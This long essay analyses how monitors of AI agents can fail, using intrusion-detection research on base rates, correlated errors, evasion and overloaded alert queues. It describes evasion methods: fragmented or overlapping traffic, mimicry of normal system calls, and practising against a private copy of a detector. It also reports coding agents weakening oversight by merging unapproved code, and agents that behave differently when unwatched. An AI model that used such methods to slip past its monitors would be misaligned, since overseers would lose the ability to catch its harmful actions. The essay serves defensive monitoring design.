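Monitors built on different models can still share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers between models with the same developer or architecture. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so upgrading both monitors could make them less independent. In one case, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got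 wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests some reasons, including overlapping training data and similar architectures and fine-tuning on human feedback. It found that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even quite different forecasters would show some correlation in their errors.

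None of these experiments measured monitors reading the actions of AI agents, and rare false alerts could be more or less correlated than ordinary wrong answers. But correlated errors are still a concern, because AI developers often build monitors from their own internal models, as *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out. Such monitors may share blind spots with each other and with the agent they watch.

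A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence. In the deleted-folder example, a second model reading the same transcript would probably repeat the mistake, whereas a person or program that could look up who had asked for the deletion would not. An operator can measure how often the second monitor repeats the first one's mistakes by having it judge a sample of the first one's false alerts. The formula needs this rate rather than the second monitor's false-positive rate on ordinary actions.

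### Judging whole sessions

An operator could also classify whole sessions instead of single actions, where a session is everything an agent does on one task. Suppose the ten million actions in the invented example belong to 50,000 sessions of 200 actions each, and the ten harmful actions fall in ten different sessions. The base rate then rises from one in a million actions to one in 5,000 sessions.

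This alone barely improves precision. If the monitor still judges each action separately and flags a session whenever it flags any action in it, a harmless session has 200 chances to set off a false alert, and about 18 per cent of harmless sessions would do so. The monitor would produce roughly 9,000 false alerts a day, and its precision would be 0.09 per cent instead of 0.08.

The benefit comes only if the monitor uses the rest of the session to interpret each action. A monitor that read entire sessions and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones would raise about 50 false alerts a day. If it still caught eight of the ten harmful sessions, its precision would be 14 per cent. The operator would have to test whether a real monitor could keep the same error rates on much longer text.

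Some harm is visible only across a whole session, because no single step looks wrong. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of invented action sequences, tests whether models can predict an unethical outcome from early steps that each seem defensible. The models generally did better when they were given more of the steps. But when models that reasoned in writing missed a bad sequence, they had often judged each step in isolation or accepted a procedure because it looked official. A monitor that is given the whole session may still judge its steps one at a time.

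A monitor that judges a session only after it ends also cannot prevent anything in it. The monitor could instead reread the session so far before each risky action, but each check would be another chance to be wrong, so the operator would need to count false alerts over the complete session.

### The missing base rate

All the precision figures for the invented monitor depend on the assumption of ten harmful actions a day. Nobody knows the true number for any large group of deployed agents. The next table shows how the same monitors perform at other base rates, again assuming independent errors.

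| Base rate | Precision with one check | Precision with two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 88% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 7% |

Estimates made for other purposes don't establish how often models misbehave. *PreAct-Bench* calculates precision using a base rate of 8 per cent, roughly the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, but acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for the rate of misbehaviour by models themselves. A detector that correctly classifies 90 per cent of both malicious and benign events has a precision of 44 per cent at that base rate, but only 0.09 per cent at a base rate of one in 10,000.

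Some of the best evidence on real agents comes from the research group Transluce. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to search about 8,600 sessions with coding agents for two kinds of misbehaviour. One was weakening monitoring or review without permission, for instance by merging unapproved code. Severe cases of this were found in 1.9 per cent of sessions from a public collection, but in 0.0 per cent (at most one case) of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own work.

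A monitor that catches 80 per cent of such sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would have a precision of about 61 per cent on the public collection and no more than about 2 per cent at Transluce. A vendor could honestly quote either figure. The difference may come from the tasks, users, models or instructions, and the data can't separate these. Zhang warns against comparing models with each other, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

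The 1.9 per cent figure itself comes from a detector, the judging model. If that model had wrongly flagged even 1 per cent of harmless sessions, about half of the severe cases would be false positives. Zhang and her colleagues refined their instructions to the judge to avoid this, but measuring any low base rate requires a detector with an even lower false-positive rate, or people who check the cases by hand. The severe cases include careless shortcuts as well as anything resembling sabotage, which may be much rarer. As with failed attacks at the supercomputing centre, the definition of harm can change the measured rate by orders of magnitude.

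A very low false-positive rate is hard to establish. On *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-5.4 achieved a precision of 100 per cent, meaning it raised no false alerts. But the benchmark contains only about 500 harmless sequences, and zero errors in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.6 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one harmless event in 100,000, an operator would need to test it on about 300,000 harmless examples without a false alert.

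The base rate may also change after the operator has measured it. A new version of a model can have different habits, and an agent that behaves well on routine coding might misbehave when a task is impossible or when it believes that nobody is watching. Harmful actions may also come in bursts, because thousands of agents can run on the same model and share its faults. Suppose the invented operator's 3,650 harmful actions a year all happened on one day. On every other day, the first monitor would raise its usual 10,000 or so alerts, all of them false. On the day of the burst, it would raise about 12,900, and 23 per cent of them would be real. Its average precision over the year would still be 0.08 per cent.

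## How attackers adapted to intrusion detectors and how defenders replied

The precision formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but an intruder who knows how a detector works can change an attack until the detector misses it. Security researchers call this evasion and have studied it in intrusion detectors since the 1990s.

### Two readings of the same traffic

Computers often break a message into pieces before sending it, and the receiving machine puts the pieces back together. Suppose a detector protects the palindrome checker by flagging anything longer than 64 bytes, and an attacker sends the 120 letters that crash the checker as two pieces of 60. If the detector examines each piece separately, it flags neither, and the checker crashes after its machine joins them.

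Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, tested four popular commercial intrusion detectors using a well-known attack on web servers. All four detected the attack when it was sent in the usual way. Ptacek and Newsham then sent it in unusual ways and compared each product's alerts with what a real target machine had received. None detected the attack in fragmented traffic, and a skilled attacker could have evaded any of them completely.

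The tests had some gaps. Ptacek and Newsham could reach one product only over the internet, through an organisation that already used it, so they had to skip many tests. Another product was a general monitoring engine rather than a finished intrusion detector. Ptacek and Newsham also warn against ranking the products by how many tests they failed, because a single bug could cause many failures.

Vendors could fix the handling of fragments, but it is harder to handle pieces of a message that overlap and contradict each other. The standards for IPv4 and TCP, two of the internet's basic protocols, don't specify which version the receiver should keep, and operating systems differ. If the detector keeps the older version and the protected machine keeps the newer one, the detector may see harmless text while the machine receives an attack. The detector can't determine from the traffic alone which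 version the machine will keep.

Automatic responses made matters worse because an attacker can forge the sender's address on some kinds of traffic. A fake attack that appears to come from an important server could make the detector cut that server off. Ptacek and Newsham advise operators never to respond automatically to attacks that are easy to forge. The fake crashes in the 2016 contest exploited the same weakness.

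### Putting traffic into one form

Detectors work poorly if they simply raise an alert whenever they find contradictory pieces, as Handley, Paxson and Kreibich explain in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001). Ordinary networks carry a fair amount of strange but harmless traffic, and such an alert would show only that an attack might be under way.

They also considered having the detector follow every possible reading of the traffic. For example, if an attacker sends two candidates for each letter of a four-letter word, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible words, including "nice" and "root". With 20 such choices, the detector would have to track more than a million versions. Putting a detector on every machine would remove the ambiguity but would be harder to manage than watching a few network links. A database of how each machine behaves might also work, if someone could build one for a large site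 and keep it correct.

Handley and colleagues proposed a traffic normaliser, a device that rewrites ambiguous traffic before it reaches either the detector or the protected machine. If two contradictory pieces arrive, the normaliser can replace the second with a copy of the first. This works whichever version the attacker intended, because the detector and the machine then receive the same data. They identified more than 70 corrections of this kind.

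Normalising has drawbacks. Some corrections break legitimate tools, such as one that maps the route between two computers by sending packets that expire along the way. The normaliser also has to remember details of each connection, so an attacker can try to exhaust its memory. When overloaded, it can block traffic rather than let attacks through unseen, as a detector that only listens would. But an attacker may then be able to cut off legitimate users by overloading it. A patient attacker can also keep a connection open until the normaliser restarts and loses its record of how the connection began.

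Handley and colleagues point out that a normaliser for incoming traffic does not cover attacks from a machine inside the network on one outside, unless the site installs a second. An AI agent running on a company's computers would be inside the network.

### The same gap in 2025

Two widely used detectors, Snort and Suricata, adopted a version of the database idea. Operators can specify which operating system each machine runs, and the detector reassembles traffic as that system would. A third, Zeek, applies the same rules to every machine. In *Overlapping data in network protocols*, Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025) tested all three on the nine ways two pieces can overlap, for each of four operating system families. The table shows how many of these 36 combinations each detector reassembled differently from the machine.

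| Detector | IPv4 | IPv6 | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | 4 (11%) | 6 (17%) | 1 (3%) |
| Suricata | 8 (22%) | 9 (25%) | 1 (3%) |
| Zeek | 9 (25%) | 28 (78%) | 11 (31%) |

Snort and Suricata rely on descriptions of operating systems published in 2005 and 2007. Windows and Linux have since changed how they handle overlapping IPv4 pieces. Even a description that is correct for simple cases may fail on more complex ones. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) compared Snort and Suricata with recent versions of Windows, Debian and OpenBSD. Both detectors matched all three systems on every two-piece TCP overlap, but with three pieces, only Snort and Windows matched in every case.

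These percentages count types of overlap, not real traffic, so they don't measure how often attackers succeed. A single mismatch can be enough to hide an attack if the attacker knows about it, but not every mismatch can be used this way. Snort's IPv4 and IPv6 mismatches only let an attacker send text that Snort would accept and the protected machine would ignore, which could cause false alerts.

### Attacks that look normal

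A detector on the protected machine avoids much of this ambiguity because it can record what programs do there. Wagner and Soto (2002) showed in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* that an attacker may still be able to evade such a detector by imitating normal behaviour.

A detector called pH records system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. During training, it learns which sequences of six calls occur in normal use. It then treats unfamiliar sequences as signs of an attack and slows the program down. The delay doubles with each unfamiliar sequence among the last 128 calls, so ten unfamiliar sequences produce a delay of 1,024 time units.

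Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file-transfer server for two days and checked that it detected an existing attack on that server. They then searched by computer for a longer sequence of calls that would do the same harm but contain only runs of calls that pH had seen in training. The search could pad the attack with calls that have no effect.

At first the search found no sequence that would get past pH, because three of the calls in the attack never occurred in normal use. The researchers rewrote the attack without them. It no longer gave the intruder an interactive session, but it still created a secret administrator account. This time the search found a sequence of more than 130 calls, eight of which carried out the attack, and every run of calls that pH checked matched its record of normal use.

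The experiment covered one detector, one server program and one attack, and Wagner and Soto never ran the final sequence as a live attack. They assumed an intruder could predict roughly what pH had learned and could take over the server without making unusual calls, which they admit is not always possible. They also say it isn't clear how serious the threat is in practice.

### Recording more and permitting less

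pH ignored the details of each call, so it couldn't distinguish opening a harmless library file from opening the password file. Wagner and Soto recommend recording those details and noting which calls fail. Researchers later built detectors that learn what the details normally look like.

They also recommend keeping the profile of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. Their failed first search shows why this helps, since the attacker had to avoid every call missing from the profile.

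An operator can also limit what a program is allowed to do. A file-transfer server has no reason to change the password file, so an enforced rule against doing so would have stopped this attack, however normal its system calls looked. But attackers adapt to limits too. The original attack, which Wagner and Soto had picked more or less at random, already included steps for escaping a common restriction that confines a program to one folder, as did many unrelated attack scripts.

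Attackers can do some kinds of harm without making unusual system calls. Wagner and Soto imagine a hijacked mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from the chief executive. The program has to read and send email to do its job, so monitoring its system calls would not reveal the change, and limiting its permissions would not prevent it.

### Why learned detectors were little used

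pH is an anomaly detector, meaning that it learns what is normal and flags anything else. By 2010, researchers had published many promising results for anomaly detectors, but few organisations used them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, one of the inventors of the normaliser, tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010).

Machine learning is better at recognising familiar things than at identifying new ones. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary email, but an anomaly detector may have examples only of normal traffic. Those examples are sufficient if they cover nearly everything normal, which is hard to achieve because traffic varies enormously, even on one network over a few hours.

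Sommer and Paxson also argue that errors have unusually serious consequences in intrusion detection. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but a false alert takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. An analyst who receives an alert about unusual traffic still has to work out whether the cause is an attack or, say, a new backup program.

Detectors could get good results more easily in studies than on working networks, because researchers often tested them on old or simulated data that was more regular than live traffic. Organisations rarely share real traffic because it contains private information. Sommer and Paxson recommend giving a detector a narrow task and finding out what it has learned, rather than only reporting its score.

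### Test scores that were too high

Later reviews found similar problems across security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2020) checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common mistakes, including neglecting the base rate, testing only in a laboratory and making the wrong assumptions about the attacker. Each paper contained at least three, according to *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (2026). *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models in security and found at least one of nine mistakes in every paper.

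A recent experiment shows how much one such mistake can matter. A single attack can produce thousands of nearly identical records of network connections. If researchers split these records at random between training and test data, a detector can score well by recognising near-copies. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) first reproduced published results with a random split, then kept each attack campaign entirely in either the training set or the test set.

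The table shows the random-split result and the best result from each harder test. The F1 score combines precision *p* and detection rate *d* as 2*pd* / (*p* + *d*), so it is high only if both are high.

| Test | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 data, random split | 99.7% | 99.6% | 0.997 |
| 2017 data, new campaigns | 47% | 80% | 0.596 |
| Corrected 2017 data, new campaigns | 91% | 99% | 0.949 |
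| Trained on 2017 data, tested on 2018 data | 68% | 90% | 0.776 |
| Trained on 2018 data, tested on 2017 data | 40% | 54% | 0.459 |

The original 2017 data also contained wrongly labelled records, and the score was much higher on a corrected version. Campos didn't try a random split on the corrected data, so we can't tell how much of the original drop came from the split and how much from the labelling errors. The transfer results are perhaps more worrying, because the 2017 and 2018 attacks used largely the same tools on different networks.

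Even 0.949 overstates how well the detector would perform where attacks are rare. About a quarter of the corrected records are attacks, and the figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3 per cent. If only one record in 10,000 were an attack, the same detector's precision would be about 3 per cent.

Some of the good results also looked suspicious. On the 2018 data, one model was surprisingly good at detecting an attack that plants malicious code in web pages, even though the data didn't include message contents, where that code would appear. Campos suspects the model learned a quirk of how the dataset's creators staged the attack.

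Campos's results show that the evaluation problems Sommer and Paxson described were still inflating published scores in 2026. Campos tested standard methods on public datasets, so the results don't measure how well commercial detectors work.

### An attacker who can practise

Even a careful split has a limitation, because nobody chose the attacks in the test set to beat the detector. A detector that catches 95 per cent of an attack's variations will score about 95 per cent on a random sample of them. But an attacker with a private copy of the detector can try 50 variations and, if each has an independent chance of being caught, has a 92 per cent chance of finding one that the detector misses. The attacker can then use only that variation, which reduces the detection rate against this attacker to zero.

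Wagner and Soto's search was a more efficient way of doing this. The language-model attackers in the CAGE simulations practised in a similar way.

If the attacker had to practise on the real system and the first alert ended the attempt, the chance of success in this example would be 5 per cent. A detector's score on past attacks is therefore much more informative when attackers can't practise in private.

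Adding the missed variation to the training data raises the score again, but the attacker can repeat the search. Wagner and Soto therefore recommend that anyone proposing a new detector analyse how an attacker might evade it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that researchers have spent a decade developing methods for such tests.

### Checking what an agent's commands do

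Like a network detector, an agent monitor may see an action without knowing its effect on the computer. If an agent runs a script called "cleanup", for example, the monitor sees that name in the transcript, but what the script deletes depends on its contents, the current folder and the computer's settings. A monitor that also receives the operating system's record of file changes has to infer much less.

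That record comes too late to prevent a deletion, so an operator could normalise risky commands before the monitor judges them. A program could replace the script's name with its contents and each shortcut with a full file path. The computer should then run that exact version. If it ran the original command instead, it could run a script that had changed since the monitor approved it. As with network traffic, normalising would probably slow or break some legitimate work.

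Records of effects have limits too, because a dishonest agent that changes one word in a report it was supposed to edit leaves the same list of changed files as an honest agent.

When operators test a monitor, they should not split the actions from one incident between the data used to build it and the test data. Otherwise the monitor may be recognising near-copies of the data it was built on, as the network detectors did. Staged incidents need particular care, because a monitor could learn to recognise the staging. It would also help to give testers full knowledge of the monitor and let them revise their attempts to evade it after each failure. The number of attempts they needed could then be reported alongside the detection rate on past incidents.

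## Alert queues in security operations centres

Detecting an attack helps only if somebody acts on the alert. In 2013, intruders installed malware on the network of the US retailer Target to steal customers' credit card data. A new $1.6 million detection system raised an alert, and analysts in Bangalore passed it to the company's security operations centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), who describe the case in *99% False Positives*, suggest that the Minneapolis staff may have doubted the alert. The system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is not unusual, because false alerts have made most centres wary of automatic responses that could disrupt the business.

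### The path of one alert

Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres. One interviewee described a customer that sells a "drop table", presumably a fold-down side table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes a table of data in a common database language, and attackers sometimes type such commands into web forms. A detection rule looks for those words in network traffic, so it raises an alert every time the customer sells one of these tables.

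The detector sends this alert to a central system that collects alerts and logs from many tools and combines related ones. An analyst opens it and tries to work out what happened, perhaps by checking which programs were running on the server and whether the activity is continuing. The analyst can close the alert, pass it to a senior colleague or, at a centre that works for other companies, report it to the customer. Someone who knows what the shop sells can close this one almost immediately, while a new analyst might spend much longer on it. The centre can't turn the rule off, because a real attack would contain the same words.

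Much of an analyst's work is finding out things that no detector records. One team investigated a flood of unusual network messages before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another was misled by a customer's network that went quiet on Fridays because the staff worked a different week. Analysts who serve outside customers also have a reason to forward doubtful alerts, because they fear looking incompetent or being fined if they miss something.

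### When alerts start going unread

The number of alerts a team can read in a day follows from three quantities:

capacity = analysts × reading time per analyst / time per alert

In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a laboratory experiment on intrusion alerts, people working without AI help took an average of 187 seconds per alert, so three minutes is a reasonable estimate. At that rate, five analysts who each spend six hours a day reading alerts can read 600 a day (5 × 360 / 3).

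| Alerts arriving per day | Unread at the end of the day | Share unread |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0% |
| 700 | 100 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 4,400 | 88% |

At 700 alerts a day, the backlog reaches 1,000 after ten days and keeps growing. Ndichu and colleagues call the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision the uninvestigated rate. A high uninvestigated rate has the same effect on security as a lower detection rate. If a detector catches 80 per cent of attacks but analysts open a random 12 per cent of its alerts, they will see fewer than one attack in ten.

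Delays begin before the team reaches its limit, because alerts don't arrive evenly. A rough calculation treats the five analysts as one reader who finishes an alert every 0.6 minutes. If arrivals and reading times vary at random and the team uses a share *u* of its capacity, an alert waits on average:

0.6 × *u* / (1 − *u*) minutes

The wait is three minutes at 500 alerts a day and about an hour at 594, which is 99 per cent of capacity. Bursts lengthen it further. The 1,101 alerts that the intruder set off at the US supercomputing facility would have taken this team nearly two days to work through.

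Some real centres are far past this point. Alahmadi and colleagues also surveyed 20 practitioners, of whom 45 per cent received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, but some at large companies received over 100,000, with fewer than 20 analysts. Even 20 analysts reading for six hours each would have about four seconds per alert. Ndichu and colleagues list ways people cope with such volumes, such as suppressing whole types of alert, skimming by severity or relying on a tool's severity score. An attacker who knows which alerts a team ignores can hide among them.

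### What analysts call a false positive

The 99 per cent in the title *99% False Positives* comes from one lead analyst's description of the alerts at one centre, not from a measurement. Survey respondents' figures varied. One found a real threat in about one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

In the interviews, some analysts distinguished between a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security has happened, and a "benign trigger", where a rule correctly matches activity that is legitimate. One rule, for example, detects old versions of Java with known flaws. It works as intended, but many companies knowingly keep old versions, so it produces a huge number of alerts that nobody will act on. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the alerts analysts call false positives are benign triggers. This fits the supercomputing facility's records, in which about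 half of all alerts came from harmless activity that correctly matched a rule.

A better rule would prevent a false alarm, but filtering out a benign trigger requires knowledge of the particular organisation, such as which machines have to run old software. Until somebody supplies that knowledge, benign triggers take up an analyst's time, as false alarms do.

The distinction may also explain why studies disagree about how much false positives bother analysts, who may not blame a detector for alerts that are technically correct. In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Yet only six thought that current intrusion detectors were inadequate, and seven disagreed. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners did not regard false positives as a significant problem.

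Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through senior managers, and most of the centres were in Britain and belonged to security companies. The interviews show how some analysts work and what they think, but not how common those practices and views are.

### An experiment on false alarms

Alert fatigue is the decline in reviewers' attention and accuracy when they face too many alerts, most of them false. *TIPS #32* (Shook, 2025), an investor's blog post, cites an experiment in which analysts facing many false alarms had 47 per cent lower precision and responded 40 per cent more slowly. The experiment's results, reported in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), are less clear than Shook's summary suggests.

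Layman and Roden recruited 52 volunteers through computing mailing lists, a university's IT security office and two security courses. Each played a junior analyst deciding whether to escalate simulated alerts about "impossible travel", in which someone logs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. A login from Seattle and another from Moscow less than two hours later might mean that someone stole a password, or that the user has a VPN that disguises their location. Participants had a guide with typical travel times and risk levels for each city, but nobody told them whether their decisions were right.

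One group saw equal numbers of true and false alerts, while 86 per cent of the other group's alerts were false. Layman and Roden excluded one person who failed an attention check, which left 25 participants in the first group and 26 in the second.

| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| True and false alerts shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| True alerts escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of escalations (median) | 80% | 33% |
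| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |

The 47 per cent is a fall in precision of 47 percentage points, from 80 to 33 per cent. Most of it probably comes from the lower base rate of true alerts in the second group, rather than from how well people judged them. The reported averages imply that the first group escalated 78 per cent of true alerts and about 28 per cent of false ones. At exactly those rates, people given the second group's alerts would have escalated about 5.5 true alerts and 12 false ones, for a precision of 31 per cent, close to the reported 33. The averages also imply that the second group escalated only about 23 per cent of its false alerts.

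The slower responses are harder to interpret. People may have had to think harder because they rarely saw a true alert to compare with, or true alerts may be quicker to judge. If a true alert took about 8 seconds and a false one about 24, the different mixes of true and false alerts would produce roughly the observed averages of 15.6 and 21.4 seconds. Layman and Roden did not compare the times for true and false alerts.

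The experiment also didn't test fatigue in the usual sense. Every session lasted under an hour, and the two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration. It can't rule out a moderate decline in detection either, because each person in the second group saw only seven true alerts. That group escalated 69 per cent of them on average, compared with 78 per cent in the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

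Other experiments that Layman and Roden discuss suggest that detection suffers when true alerts are much rarer. Sawyer and Hancock found that people missed more malicious emails, but only when 99 per cent of the emails were harmless. In other studies, people who were told that an alarm was right 25 per cent of the time responded to about 25 per cent of its alarms. If this pattern continued down to 1 per cent, people would ignore nearly every real attack. However, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), the thesis behind the experiment, suggests that analysts grow comfortable with many false alarms, which teach them what normal activity looks like, though this view rests partly on personal experience.

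Alert fatigue is plausible, and many analysts describe something like it, but there is little controlled evidence for it. No experiment discussed here followed working analysts for months. Reading time also limits how many alerts an analyst can review, and that limit is much better established, since it would apply even to people who never got tired.

### How automated triage works

Automated triage reduces or reorders the queue before a person sees it. The simplest step is grouping, which could turn the 1,101 alerts from one intruder into a single case if the program detects that they share a cause. Ranking leaves the queue the same length but puts the most suspicious cases first, so it determines which alerts go unread. If the team can read 600 of 5,000 alerts, ranking solves the problem only if the real attacks are in the top 12 per cent.

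A program can also close alerts it classifies as harmless and escalate the rest. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one such system, AACT, which learns to imitate analysts' past decisions. In newer systems, a language model searches logs and other records, as an analyst would, before closing or escalating each alert.

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found that only a few had tested a system in a working centre. Most of the evidence on grouping alerts came from public benchmarks and simulations.

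In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent investigated 794 incidents, 475 real and 319 false. It missed 14 of the real ones (3 per cent) and escalated 85 of the false ones (27 per cent). The paper compares this with experienced analysts, who typically miss 10 to 15 per cent of real incidents and escalate 20 to 30 per cent of false ones. But those figures describe analysts' work in general, as no analysts judged the same 794 incidents.

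About 60 per cent of the test incidents were real, a far higher share than in most queues. If the agent kept the same error rates on 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, it would close about 7,330 and escalate 2,670. The five analysts can read 600, so more than 2,000 would go unread.

Having analysts review every alert would not prevent all errors, even with enough staff. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates analysts who recognise 90 per cent of real attacks. When they reviewed only 12 per cent of alerts and the system acted on the rest, the detection rate was 97.1 per cent and the false-positive rate was 12.6 per cent. When they reviewed every alert, the false-positive rate fell to 0.7 per cent, but the detection rate also fell, to 88.5 per cent, because the analysts dismissed some real attacks. These figures follow directly from the assumed 90 per cent recognition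 rate, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not measure it.

In a field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working centre real alerts from that centre. The employees' verdicts were correct in 83 per cent of cases, but they could hardly ever give a correct justification. The percentage is only a rough guide to analysts' accuracy, since the study covered 12 people at one centre. The poor justifications are a problem for anyone who wants to train a triage program on analysts' written reasons or use those reasons to check its work.

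AI can also help analysts without deciding for them. In *ContextBuddy*, guidance about which features of an alert to examine raised accuracy from 65 to 87 per cent and cut the average time from 187 to 142 seconds. Judging by its statistics, the study had only 13 participants, and an iterative version of the guidance brought almost no improvement. At 142 seconds per alert, the five analysts could read about 760 alerts a day instead of 600, which would help a slightly overloaded team but not one that received 5,000 a day.

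### Alerts closed by mistake

An analyst who opens a harmless alert that a program has escalated will find nothing wrong and can report the mistake. But if the program closes a real alert, the alert leaves the queue and nobody has a reason to look at it again. The operator may learn of the attack months later from the damage, or never. Closing real alerts also shortens the queue, which makes the program appear to be working well.

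The mistake can also lead to others if the program learns from past decisions, because a real attack that it dismissed may enter its training data as an example of harmless activity.

Rechecking a random sample of closed alerts is a weak way to find mistakes. In the example of 10,000 alerts a day, the agent with the *SIR-Bench* error rates would wrongly close about 0.3 real alerts a day among 7,330 closures, or one in 25,000. An analyst who rechecked 100 closed alerts every day would find a mistake about once in eight months, but would see dozens of false alarms in a day spent on escalated alerts. An operator who adjusted the agent based on the errors people noticed would therefore keep making it close more alerts.

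Rechecking the alerts the program closed with the least confidence would be more efficient. So would planting alerts from staged attacks and counting how many it closes, although staged attacks test it only on known kinds of attack.

The program's records can also show when it closed an alert on little evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested language-model triage on 1,247 alerts and found that models often dismissed real attacks after their searches returned no records. A search may return nothing because nothing happened, because the model searched for the wrong name, or because nobody kept the log. The study's own system, AIDA, averaged 4.3 searches or other tool calls per investigation and always retrieved at least one record before its final decision on a real attack, but it still dismissed seven real attacks.

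The study also recommends considering the share of missed attacks together with the share of alerts sent to analysts, because a program that escalated every alert would miss nothing but would not shorten the queue.

### Too many true alerts

A queue can overflow even when most of the reports in it are correct. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic has also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. This is the work of a cyber reasoning system rather than an intrusion detector, but the reports go to the maintainers of each project, who, like security analysts, have limited time.

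Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted its entries on 2 November 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
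| Withdrawn | 419 |

According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, while total findings rose by 11,813. Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

Anthropic's own dashboard shows more fixes for the same date, with patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). The two counts appear to cover almost the same reports, since the ledger's 217 and 4,866 add up to 5,083. It is unclear why the ledger marks so many fewer as fixed. By either count, at least 87 per cent of the reported flaws had no patch.

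Garrity also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. This is unfair to the maintainers and to Anthropic, because the findings include every suspected flaw, and most had never reached a maintainer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, similarly concludes that VulnCheck's criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading. Cornelißen adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

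Human review limits the process both before and after a finding is reported. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 findings, about one in six. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the company had confirmed some flaws but not sent them out, because it and its partners lacked the capacity to handle them. Once a report is sent, the maintainers still have to read it and write a fix.

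Some of the reports are wrong. The outside firms judged 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without an independent check. According to VulnCheck, the curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

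False reports can't explain the whole backlog. Maintainers had received 1,862 reports that outside firms had confirmed. Even if all 629 patches had fixed those flaws, about two-thirds of the confirmed reports would still have had no patch. Some of the reports were recent and fixes take time, so the patched share should rise. But a better detection model would not shorten this queue and might lengthen it.

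In October 2026, Anthropic began offering an opt-in scanner whose findings maintainers sort themselves. Projects can choose whether to receive more reports, but VulnCheck objects that the arrangement shifts the checking onto maintainers.

### How many agent alerts a team can handle

An alert about an AI agent will often take longer than three minutes to review, because the reviewer may have to read a long transcript and find out what the operator wanted. If each alert takes ten minutes, the five analysts can review 180 a day, or about 150 if they keep some time free for bursts of alerts. Any time they spend approving agents' permission requests comes out of the same hours.

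The monitor in the earlier hypothetical example watched ten million actions a day, ten of them harmful. The next table shows how many analysts would be needed to read its alerts if each alert takes ten minutes and each analyst reads for six hours a day.

| Checks before an alert reaches a person | Alerts per day | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10,008 | 278 |
| Two, with independent false alerts | 107 | 3 |
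| Two, with a correlation of 0.01 | 421 | 12 |
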